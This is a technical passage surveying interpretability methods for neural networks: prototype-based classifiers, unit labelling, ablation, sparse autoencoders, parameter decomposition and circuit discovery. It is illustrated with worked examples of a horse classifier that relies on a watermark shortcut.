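A score can only describe concepts in the chosen set. If the set contains "grass" and "saddle" but not "watermark", the watermark's effect is either absent from the explanation or credited to a concept that often appears with it. Automatic extraction makes such omissions less likely, but later steps can reintroduce them. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses one language model to name the concepts from an autoencoder and another to score them, with instructions to favour those free of shortcuts such as backgrounds. This suits its purpose of building a new classifier on the approved concepts, but as an explanation of an existing network, the filtered list would leave out the shortcuts an auditor needs to know about.

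Extraction doesn't produce a unique set of concepts either. *ClasSAE* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features", and proposes aligning the features with classes during training. That could make each class's list of concepts tidier, but a concept shared by horses, dogs and bears may then be harder to recognise as shared.

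Even two sets of concepts that reconstruct the activations perfectly can lead to different accounts of the same network. In the "sum" horse classifier, one can describe every photograph by its shape and watermark, or by their sum and difference. The TCAV scores for shape and watermark are both 1.0, so two features appear to matter. The scores for the sum and difference are 1.0 and 0, because the logit rises along the sum direction for every photograph and never changes along the difference direction, so only one feature appears to matter. NMF would exclude the second pair because it contains a negative number, but that rule comes from the extraction method, and the network's predictions are equally consistent with both descriptions.

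## Classifiers that decide by comparison with prototypes

The methods described so far explain a network after training, so the researcher has to choose which concepts or clusters describe it. A prototype-based classifier leaves the researcher fewer such choices, because every prediction passes through a layer that compares the input with a fixed set of learned prototypes. The researcher can easily see how much each prototype added to a logit, but finding out what the prototype responds to is harder.

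### Comparing whole images

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built such a layer into an autoencoder. An encoder compresses each image x into a short list of numbers f(x), and a decoder turns the list back into an image. Each prototype p_j is a list of the same length. The prototype layer computes the squared distance from f(x) to every prototype, and each class logit is a weighted sum of these distances. For handwritten digits, the network used lists of 40 numbers and 15 prototypes. Training minimises

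L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂,

where the λs set the weight of each term:

- E is the usual classification loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low probability.
- R is the squared difference between each image and its decoded version.
- R₁ = (1/m) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − f(x_i)‖² pulls each of the m prototypes towards at least one training image, so that it decodes to something realistic.
- R₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖f(x_i) − p_j‖² pulls each of the n training images towards at least one prototype.

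The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network.

Training can reduce R₂ either by moving a prototype close to every facet of a class or by making the encoder give different facets nearly the same list of numbers. The reconstruction term R discourages the second, because images with the same list decode to the same picture. But R does little to stop the encoder from discarding a faint watermark, which changes so few pixels that losing it hardly affects R.

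### Comparing parts of images

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, note that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. Their network, ProtoPNet, drops the decoder and compares parts of images:

1. An ordinary convolutional network, called the backbone, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by a list of 128 to 512 numbers.
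2. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d to every patch and converts it to a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. It keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. Each class logit is a weighted sum of the similarities that remain.

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each. Training pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of its own species and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. A projection step then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that each prototype can be shown as part of a real image. Finally, training adjusts the weights between prototypes and species, pushing those that link a prototype to other species towards zero. Depending on the backbone, accuracy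 ranged from 3.5 points below to 2.9 points above that of the same network without prototypes.

To see how a prediction works, suppose a photograph has only three patches, showing a horse's ear, a watermark and some grass. The network has two prototypes for "horse" and two for "cow". Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, and ε is 0.0001.

| Prototype | d to ear patch | d to watermark patch | d to grass patch | Highest similarity |
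|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear ("horse") | 0.02 | 1.28 | 0.50 | 3.93 |
| Watermark ("horse") | 1.62 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.60 |
| Horn ("cow") | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Muzzle ("cow") | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The "horse" logit is 3.93 + 2.60 = 6.53 and the "cow" logit is 1.25 + 0.89 = 2.14, so softmax gives "horse" a probability of 98.8%.

If we paint out the ear, its patch no longer resembles any prototype. The best match for the ear prototype is then the grass, with a similarity of 1.10, and the "horse" logit falls to 3.70. Painting out only the watermark lowers the logit to 4.91. The label is still "horse" in both cases. Painting out both lowers the logit to 2.08 and changes the label to "cow". The ear and the watermark are each sufficient for the "horse" label in this photograph, and the list of similarities includes both.

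### How much of the explanation is exact

Li and colleagues write that their explanations are "loyal to what the network actually computes", and Chen and colleagues make a similar claim for ProtoPNet. The claim is correct for the last step, because each logit is exactly the weighted sum in the explanation. Setting the watermark's similarity to zero would therefore lower the "horse" logit by exactly 2.60. Attribution methods don't guarantee this for an ordinary network.

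The prototype layer in ProtoPNet is also the only path from the image to the logits, so a watermark in the image can affect the prediction only by changing the similarity to some prototype. A list of concepts chosen after training, by contrast, can leave out a watermark that the network uses.

That prototype may look like something other than what it responds to, though. The backbone computes the numbers that describe each patch, and training doesn't require them to describe only what is visible there. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* that these numbers depend on a much larger part of the photograph than the rectangle ProtoPNet displays. A prototype that looks like an ear could therefore respond partly to a nearby watermark. In a real network, painting out one region could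 also change the distances for several patches at once.

### Colour, shape or texture

To find out which properties of the visible patch produce a match, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* changes one property at a time. The method shifts the hue, reduces the saturation or contrast, warps the shape with a wave pattern, or smooths away the texture. If g is the similarity between a prototype and the original image, and ĝ is the similarity after the change, the importance of the property is

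φ = g − ĝ,

measured at the same patch in both images. The strengths of the five changes are set so that each moves the backbone's output equally far on average. A prototype's overall score for a property is the average of φ over the training images, with more weight on images that match the prototype well.

Hue, shape and texture mattered a great deal for some ProtoPNet prototypes and little for others, while saturation and contrast had moderate effects across prototypes. One prototype showed a bird's webbed red feet. Its similarity scores depended mainly on hue, and the closest test images from other species confirmed that it represented red feet rather than webbed ones. Another seemed to show a red eye but responded to the light and dark stripes around the eye, so it also matched birds with black eyes.

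The same prototype can also match different images for different reasons. One prototype's overall scores ranked shape highest, but some test images matched it because of hue, texture or contrast. Because the overall scores are averages, they may hide the different ways a single prototype can lead to a label.

The examples are more convincing than the statistical check. The paper compares the overall scores from training and test images and reports very small p-values as confirmation that they don't differ, but a small p-value is normally evidence of a difference. The five properties also overlap, since smoothing the texture can slightly alter the shape.

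### Where alternative routes appear

ProtoPNet's class-level explanation is a list of the class's prototypes and their weights. Like a list of concept scores, it doesn't show which features usually appear together in photographs.

The number of prototypes is also a poor measure of how many routes lead to a class. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, showed its neck. The neck can therefore add to the class's logit five times, and removing one of these prototypes may have little effect.

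Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also found the opposite problem in synthetic images, where each class had two shapes that no other class contained. ProtoPNet had two prototypes per class, but both covered much the same thing instead of one shape each. They explain that recognising one shape was enough, so training did not push the network to learn the other. The prototypes may still explain the network accurately, because it may well ignore a shape it doesn't need. But they often covered parts of several shapes, so the second shape could still have affected the similarities.

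Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, place one prototype at each branching point of a binary tree. If the nearest image patch is at distance δ from the prototype, the image goes right with weight exp(−δ) and left with weight 1 − exp(−δ). Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities. The network's prediction is the average of these probabilities over all leaves, with each leaf weighted by the product of the weights along the path to it.

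Suppose the first branching point tests for a watermark and sends matching images to a "horse" leaf. The others go to a second point, which tests for a horse's shape and sends matches to another "horse" leaf and the rest to a "cow" leaf. Let δ be 0.1 for a feature that is present and 2 for one that is absent. A photograph with both features gets a 99.1% probability of "horse". Removing either feature lowers the probability only to 91.8%, but removing both lowers it to 25.2%. The most likely path for the original photograph goes from the watermark test to the first "horse" leaf, so an explanation that shows only this path omits the shape.

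When Nauta and colleagues used only the most likely path through the tree, 99.9% of the predictions stayed the same, so showing a single path loses little. A path contained 8.3 decisions on average. After pruning, the tree for the 200 bird species had about 202 prototypes, a tenth as many as ProtoPNet. It was also more accurate (82.2% against 79.2%), but the two networks had different backbones, so the accuracies aren't directly comparable.

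The tree's small size limits how many routes it can show. A binary tree with 202 branching points has 203 leaves, or about one per species, so most species can have only one leaf. Any alternative ways of recognising those species must be hidden in the similarities along the path.

The tree reveals some shortcuts. One branching point separates gray catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the training photographs usually show terns against sky or water.

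### What people can read from the prototypes

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) tested how well people understood six such classifiers: ProtoPNet; its variants Deformable ProtoPNet, SPARROW and TesNet; ProtoPool, which lets classes share prototypes; and ProtoTree, described above. The photographs showed birds, cars, or cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Participants judged whether a prototype highlighted a relevant part of the subject and whether it resembled the region it matched in a new photograph. They also tried to guess the classifier's prediction from its ten most active prototypes.

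| Classifier | Prototypes judged acceptable (%) | Matches judged similar (%) | Predictions guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

For every classifier, participants saw no similarity in more than half the matches between prototypes and image regions. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a classifier only needs to place an image closer to the right class's prototypes than to the others, so the matches don't have to look similar to people. For example, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on seven classes with one prototype per class, though the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

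Each of the 607 explanation sets in the guessing test showed ten prototypes with their relative strengths and class numbers. Participants could therefore often guess correctly by finding the most frequent class number, without understanding any of the image parts. This would explain how people predicted ProtoPNet's decisions 96% of the time while rejecting most of its matches.

ProtoPool's prototypes were each shown with three class numbers, which makes counting harder, so its low score may be partly due to the display. However, the selection of photographs favoured ProtoPool, because the test used only those for which the ten prototypes alone gave the same prediction as the full network. On the bird photographs, this was true of 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, rising to 39% with 100 of its 202 prototypes. Sharing prototypes reduces the number a reader has to learn, but each decision in this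 network depends on many of them.

In a smaller study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 15 people saw only the prototypes and guessed which of ten everyday classes they belonged to. They guessed correctly 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, whose first few prototypes on a path are not specific to any class. But people may have recognised the objects, as with the VITAL pictures. They rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes as fully useful.

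### Several patches and separate channels

Showing several examples of a prototype can make it less ambiguous. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues replace each prototype point with a ball. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity, so the explanation can show all the training patches in the ball. Their method, ProtoConcepts, works with several existing designs, but the size of the ball matters. In a version based on ProtoPool, balls with a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 prototypes with any training patch inside, and removing the empty ones lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a starting radius of 4.5, 188 prototypes remained and accuracy hardly changed.

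For the male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet showed a patch with a red throat, which a viewer would naturally take as the reason for the match. The patches in a ProtoConcepts ball suggested a broader pattern of a gray head, a red or gray throat and a white breast. They show that the ProtoConcepts network treats visibly different throats as equivalent at that prototype. Because the two networks were trained separately, this doesn't establish what the ProtoPNet prototype responded to.

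Ma and colleagues gave people a network's two most likely classes, without their probabilities, and asked which one the network had predicted. Participants chose correctly 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, where guessing would give 50%. The improvement was statistically significant, but the test used only ten photographs. ProtoPNet's score is far below the 96% that Davoodi and colleagues measured, so such results depend heavily on what participants see and which answers they can choose from.

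Another approach limits each prototype to a single input channel. Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, work with climate and satellite data, in which each channel holds a separate variable, such as temperature or wind. Their network encodes each channel separately, compares the result with that channel's prototypes, and combines all the similarities in one linear layer. They report performance comparable to that of standard networks.

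This design partly answers the objection about the backbone, because a match with a wind prototype can't depend on temperature. It can still depend on an unexpected property of the wind pattern. Separating the channels makes less sense for ordinary photographs, whose red, green and blue channels together encode a single property, colour. The design also limits what the network can learn, because the final layer only adds up the channels' contributions. A wind pattern therefore always has the same effect on a logit, even if it is evidence for the class only when the temperature is high.

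## Explaining hidden units one at a time

Prototype-based classifiers have a layer designed for people to read. Ordinary networks lack one, but researchers can still describe their hidden units one by one, before choosing a class to explain. An explanation of "horse" then lists the units that matter for the horse logit and describes each one. The list can include a watermark that appears on very few horse photographs, if some unit responds to it. The list shows less about how the units combine, and a unit often corresponds poorly to any single feature.

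### How a unit gets a description

The simplest description of a unit is a set of top-activating examples. A researcher runs a large collection of images through the network and looks at the few that activate the unit most. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) does this for a network that classifies 365 kinds of place, and highlights the region of each image where the unit was most active. The top nine images for unit 115 in one layer showed beds.

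Top examples can mislead because they show only a unit's highest activations. Suppose the horse classifier has a unit that adds shape and watermark. Its activation is 2 on the 10 photographs with both features and 1 on the other 90. The top ten images are all watermarked horses, so a reader would probably call the unit a detector of watermarked horses, although it is active on all 100 photographs.

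Naming units by eye is also slow and subjective. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replace it with a measurement. They use a collection of images in which people have outlined many concepts, and proceed as follows:

1. Record the unit's grid of activations for every image.
2. Choose a threshold that only the unit's strongest activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
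4. For each concept, compute the overlap score IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|, where M is the set of marked pixels in the whole collection and C is the set of pixels that show the concept.
5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest score.

The scores are usually low, even for units that match a concept well. If a unit marks 10,000 pixels, the collection has 100,000 pixels of grass, and 6,000 pixels belong to both sets, the score is 6,000/104,000, or about 0.06. The unit marks mostly grass, but because the threshold is high, it marks only a small part of all the grass. A results page from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where the method originated, counts a unit as matching a concept if it scores at least 0.04. In one layer, 99 of 256 units passed, together matching 61 concepts. Units whose best matches were "grass", "hair" and "boat" fell just short, at 0.03, so the number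 of "interpretable" units depends heavily on the researcher's choice of cutoff.

The label also depends on the list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues used 1,198 concepts, but a unit that detects watermarks can get the right label only if watermarks are on the list. The method also works on other kinds of image if somebody has outlined suitable concepts in them. *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* applies it to medical scans, to find out whether a network has separate filters for features such as swelling and dead tissue.

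### Descriptions from a model of images and text

More recent methods get their labels from models such as CLIP, so nobody has to outline concepts by hand. In SemanticLens, a method that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) present in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, a program takes about 30 top-activating images for each unit. It uses an attribution method to find the part of each image that activated the unit, and crops away the rest. CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists, *u*, represents the unit. The program compares *u* with a text label using

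score = cos(*t*, *u*) − cos(*t*₀, *u*),

where *t* is CLIP's list for the label and *t*₀ is its list for an empty text. The unit gets the label with the highest score, or none if every score is too low.

The same comparison can be used to search a network for units that respond to a given concept. When the researchers searched a ResNet-50 for "watermark", they found units that respond to watermarks and other text printed over an image. Earlier researchers had found such units more or less by chance. A search for "person" found units that respond to hijabs and dark skin, which could be a reason to check the network for unfair treatment.

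A search can also find no matching unit, as happened for Angus and Hereford, two breeds of ox. Dreyer and colleagues suggest adding training data for these breeds, but the network might already recognise each breed by a combination of units, none of which matches it alone.

SemanticLens still depends on a data set for its examples and on a list of possible labels. It also requires a model suited to the subject, so for images of skin lesions it used a version of CLIP trained on such images. However, it leaves a unit unlabeled when no label fits, and a person can then look at the unit's examples. In the ResNet-50, this revealed units for palm trees and watermarks, neither of which was on the original list.

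### From units to a class

For the last hidden layer of most classifiers, the connection between units and a class is exact. The logit is

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_n a_n + b,

where a_i is the activation of unit i, w_i is the weight between that unit and the class, and b is a constant called the bias. Here is an example with three units and two classes:

| Unit | Activation | Weight for "horse" | Contribution | Weight for "cow" | Contribution |
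|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mane | 3 | 2 | 6 | −1 | −3 |
| Grass | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Horn | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Bias | | | −1 | | 0 |
| **Logit** | | | **4** | | **1.5** |

The grass unit has the highest activation but adds only 0.5 to the "horse" logit. Setting it to zero lowers that logit to 3.5 and the "cow" logit to 0, so "horse" leads by 3.5 instead of 2.5. Grass is therefore evidence for "horse" when only the "horse" logit is considered, but evidence against it when the two classes are compared. Setting the mane unit to zero changes the label, because the "horse" logit falls to −2 and the "cow" logit rises to 4.5.

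The formula also gives an exact class-level summary. Replacing each activation with its average over the horse photographs makes the sum equal the average horse logit. But these averages don't show which units are active together.

Earlier layers affect the logits through further nonlinear steps, so there is no such exact sum for them. SemanticLens instead uses relevance, both for these layers and for the last, and reports each unit's highest relevance on any test image of the class. Using the maximum helps find rare mechanisms. If a watermark unit adds 5 to the horse logit on only 13 of 1,300 horse photographs, its average contribution is 0.05, but its maximum is 5. However, a single odd photograph can make a unit look important.

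Dreyer and colleagues used these scores to audit the class "ox". They wrote one list of legitimate features, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and one of spurious features, such as palm trees and watermarks, and compared the units of the last hidden layer with both lists. The relevant units included some for horns and short, rough fur, but also for palm trees, carts and what the researchers call "Indian person", all of which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. They repeated the audit for 26 other classes, and each had relevant units for spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

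The paper gives the number 179 to two units in the same layer, one for long-furred animals on grass and one for "Indian person". Either one number is a misprint, or a single unit responds to both and neither label describes it fully.

To test how much the spurious features contribute to an "ox" prediction when no ox is present, the researchers generated images of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart. The network separated these from real ox photographs almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98 for each feature. When one image contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for over half the images. The spurious features therefore have a much stronger effect together, which their separate descriptions could not have shown. They may still not be enough to make the network predict "ox", since a class can be among the top five without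 ranking first.

### Switching units off

Relevance is an estimate, so researchers also ablate units and measure the effect on each class. Zhou and colleagues ablated one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero. They were responding to an earlier paper that found that units selective for one class matter little for overall accuracy and questioned whether such units were worth studying.

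Switching off the bed unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points, so the overall figure hides it almost completely. The results for the whole layer were similar. More than half of its units reduced accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class, and a waterfall unit reduced it by 50 points for "waterfall". (Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates these drops somewhat, because there were only 200 test images per class.)

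The researchers also measured each unit's selectivity for a class,

(mean activation on the class − mean activation elsewhere) / (sum of the two means).

Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. This reconciles the earlier finding with the study of individual units, because a unit the network can do without overall can still be important for a few classes.

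A drop in accuracy also roughly shows how many photographs depend on a unit. For "youth hostel", the 23-point drop is a net loss of 46 correct classifications out of 200 images. Some of the remaining images probably contain other evidence for the label, and some may not show a bed at all. Checking this would require looking at the images.

Removing several units reduces accuracy much more than removing one. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over the classes, removing five units lowered accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had hardly any effect.

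Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, studied a layer of 512 units in a scene classifier. They labeled the units using a segmentation network, so they no longer needed images with hand-drawn outlines. Removing as few as 20 units could destroy the network's ability to detect a class. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on that class stayed mostly intact.

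In that layer, the 20 units are therefore necessary as a group and almost sufficient. The other 492 can't contain a complete backup, or the network would still have recognised the class in the first test. But the 20 units may contain several routes to the same prediction. For "ski resort", one of the test classes, the important units included ones for snow, mountains, trees and houses. If the network can recognise a ski resort either by snow and mountains or by snow and houses, removing all 20 units would block both routes. Testing every subset of the 20 units would take over a million ablations, so in practice a researcher would have to group the units first, for example by their labels.

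Bau and colleagues also found that the units important for the largest number of classes match human concepts best. This makes sense if these units represent features that many classes share. Because one unit can be important for several classes, removing it to eliminate a shortcut in one class may worsen predictions for others where it represents a legitimate feature.

### How unit descriptions compare with class summaries

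Unit descriptions can help reveal rare routes to a prediction. Summaries that sample or average a class's photographs can easily miss a watermark that appears on only 1% of them. A watermark unit's top examples come from the whole data set, including other classes, so its description can be clear even if watermarked horse photographs are rare. But this helps only if the network has such a unit and the reader checks whether it affects the "horse" prediction.

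The descriptions are no better than a list of concept scores at showing how features combine. For the horse classifier, they would include "shape" and "watermark" whether the network takes the larger value, adds the two or requires both. Telling these cases apart still means ablating the units separately and together on photographs that contain both features. A PCX-style prototype does show that two features tend to be relevant in the same predictions, but not whether both are needed.

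The amount of material to read depends on whether one wants to explain a single class or all of them. A summary of one class might have eight prototypes, while 512 units with 30 examples each come to 15,360 image crops. Showing only the 20 most important units makes the list manageable for one class. But eight prototypes for each of 365 scene classes would come to 2,920, and the 512 units would be the shorter list because classes share them.

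Both approaches usually depend on a chosen data set. PCX-style class summaries need examples of the class, and if none has a watermark, the summary can't include one. A unit description can draw on examples from other classes but needs a suitable concept list or a model like CLIP. Both approaches can use synthesised images instead of examples, but these have the disadvantages described earlier, including that a unit can have several facets.

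### Polysemantic units and features without a unit

A more basic objection is that units may be the wrong parts to explain. If a unit is polysemantic, one label can't cover its unrelated features. SemanticLens measures polysemanticity by dividing the top examples into two clusters, adding up CLIP's lists in each cluster, and computing

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(*v*₁, *v*₂),

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two sums. If half the examples show cats and half show cars, and CLIP represents these by directions at right angles, the score is 1. The unit's average list then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each direction, so it matches neither label very well.

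Among the networks that Dreyer and colleagues compared, units in the narrow ResNet-18 tended to be more polysemantic, perhaps because it has fewer units to represent its features. A ResNet-50 with more extensive training had clearer units than the standard version, and a training penalty on high activations also made units easier to interpret. However, it isn't always obvious whether two features are unrelated. The standard ResNet-50 used a mop-like feature to recognise both mops and Komondors, a breed of dog whose coat looks like a mop. The unit for this feature seems polysemantic because mops and dogs are different categories, although it has a single meaning in terms of appearance.

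A feature can also lack a unit of its own. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use a small model that squeezes a list of features *x* through a layer with fewer units and then tries to restore it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀW*x* + b).

With three features, two units and b = 0, one solution is to represent the features by directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
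|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | (0, 0, 1) |

The model restores all three features perfectly as long as only one is present at a time. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. The top-activating examples for unit 1 show feature A, and those for unit 2 show B. Feature C would not appear in either description, because it makes both units negative. Ablation doesn't recover C cleanly either. If unit 2 is off, an input with only B gives the output (0, 0.25, 0.25), so the model can no longer distinguish B from C.

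This kind of spreading may explain a disappointing result with SemanticLens. Dreyer and colleagues examined a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and found units for red skin, plasters and rulers. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the last hidden layer and, separately, retrained the network on images with artificial versions of these artefacts. Both changes slightly improved accuracy on clean images. But adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced the pruned network's accuracy by over 20%, and only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. The remaining 472 units evidently still carried information about the tint. The direction of the effect is also puzzling. The red-skin units had counted as evidence against melanoma, so a red tint should have made the network more likely to classify these images correctly.

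### Sparse autoencoders

The most common response is to replace the units with directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned. The autoencoder takes the activations **a** of a layer and computes

**h** = ReLU(E**a** + **e**), **â** = D**h** + **d**,

where **h** is a list of feature activations, usually much longer than **a**, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training typically minimises

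‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σ h_i.

The first part of this loss makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features inactive on any one input. In the example with two units, an autoencoder with three features could use the directions for A, B and C, and C would then have its own top-activating examples. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied the technique to models with billions of parameters. The methods for describing units, including SemanticLens, also work on these features.

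But these features are no more unique than other extracted concepts. The horse photographs, for example, have activations (1, 0) for shape only, (0, 1) for watermark only and (1, 1) for both. A dictionary with the features "shape" and "watermark" can reconstruct all of them exactly, and its feature activations add up to 2 on a photograph with both. A larger dictionary with a third feature along the diagonal, "horse with watermark", is just as exact, but it needs only that feature for a photograph with both, with an activation of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary.

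The choice of dictionary changes the result of an ablation. In the "sum" network, switching off "watermark" affects all 30 watermarked photographs if the dictionary has two features, but only the 20 without a horse's shape if it has three, because the other 10 then use the combined feature. A reader might also conclude from the larger dictionary that the class has three routes, even though the network is the same.

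Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that split into narrower ones. Braun and colleagues add that reconstruction errors can be significant, so explanations based on the features leave out part of what the layer computes. They also doubt that sparsity is always a good stand-in for interpretability.

### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

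Braun and colleagues propose dividing up the network's weights instead of its activations. They accept that a unit-by-unit account would be perfectly accurate, but object that it would be needlessly long and that its parts would be polysemantic. A mechanism may involve several units and layers, and the weights include all of them.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one long list θ and looks for components P₁, …, P_C, each a list of the same length. Three losses guide the search:

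- *Faithfulness* penalises the difference between θ and P₁ + … + P_C, so that the components add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality* requires few components per input. The program estimates how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the most important ones, and penalises any difference from the original output.
- *Simplicity* penalises components that involve many directions or layers.

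In the model with features A, B and C, the natural solution has three components, each containing the weights for one feature and zeros elsewhere. The components add up to W, and when only A is present, A's component alone produces the correct output. APD found this kind of solution when Braun and colleagues applied it to a trained model of this type. APD also recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in a model that computes more functions than it has units and in one that spreads such functions over several layers.

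APD could help with the horse classifier's two routes by distinguishing the "sum" network from the "max" network. On a photograph with both features, the "sum" network must use both components to reach its logit of 6. The "max" network can reach its logit of 2 with one component, so minimality would favour using only one. The other route would then look inactive on those photographs, but it would still have a component because the network uses it on other photographs.

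So far this is only a possibility for real image classifiers, because the three successful tests all used toy models. Braun and colleagues say the method is hard to scale up because it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to training settings. They also don't decompose the biases, and the researcher has to choose how many components may be active.

APD's estimate of each component's importance is another weak point. Testing every combination of components would take too much computation, so APD uses slopes, as many attribution methods do. If the horse classifier used the ReLU version of the OR gate described earlier, those slopes would all be zero on the horse photographs. The shape and watermark components would then both get an importance of zero, and there would be no basis for choosing which ones to keep.

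## One behaviour, several mechanisms

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms without grouping the inputs first. Most research on mechanisms starts from a group of inputs, such as all the photographs that a network labels "horse", and looks for a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour on them. Someone who finds such a part may then reason as follows:

1. This part reproduces the network's behaviour on the whole group.
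2. Whatever reproduces a behaviour is the mechanism behind it.
3. The network therefore has a single mechanism for the group.

The second premise is false as it stands. The whole network reproduces its own behaviour on every input, but this doesn't show that it has only one mechanism. Requiring the part to be as small as possible doesn't repair the argument. If the network's behaviour depends on one mechanism for half the inputs and on another for the other half, the smallest part that reproduces that behaviour on all the inputs must contain both.

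The conclusion can fail because the network uses different mechanisms for different inputs, or because its prediction for a single input has several sufficient causes. Two explanations can also disagree merely because they describe the same mechanism in different ways. Researchers have studied the first possibility mainly in language models, which compute logits for the next word rather than for the class of an image.

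### Finding and scoring a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that still reproduces a behaviour after researchers ablate the rest. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual way of finding one. Researchers treat the model as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and choose a task. In entity binding, for example, a prompt might be "The coin is in box A, the pen is in box B. Box A contains the", and the correct next word is "coin". The procedure has four steps:

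1. Pair each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that lacks the crucial information, for instance because it asks about a box that isn't on the list.
2. Estimate how much the answer to each prompt depends on each edge.
3. Average the estimates over all prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages.
4. Give every other edge the activity it has on the counterfactual prompt, and check how well the model still answers.

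The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with the counterfactual activity on every edge. Suppose the full model favours the correct answer by 6 and the circuit favours it by 4.4, while ∅ favours the wrong answer by 2. The faithfulness is then (4.4 + 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. Scores can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

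Researchers usually accept a circuit with a score of about 0.8 or more, so the first premise holds only to a degree. The score is also an average, so a circuit that scores 0.8 may work fairly well on every prompt, or perfectly on four out of five and not at all on the fifth.

Step 3 also averages over the prompts, and the procedure returns one circuit whether or not the prompts share a mechanism, so finding one circuit is not evidence that they do.

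### One circuit for two tasks

To see what happens when a group contains two mechanisms, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from different tasks. They used 600 prompts for each circuit and kept 5% of the model's edges. These are their results for entity binding and the addition of two numbers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
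|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works for the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works for both. A reader who saw only the last row would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

The mixed circuit consists almost entirely of pieces of the other two. Of its edges, 15% appear only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. This suggests that the mixture did not lead to a more general mechanism that the separate searches missed, though the two tasks do share some parts.

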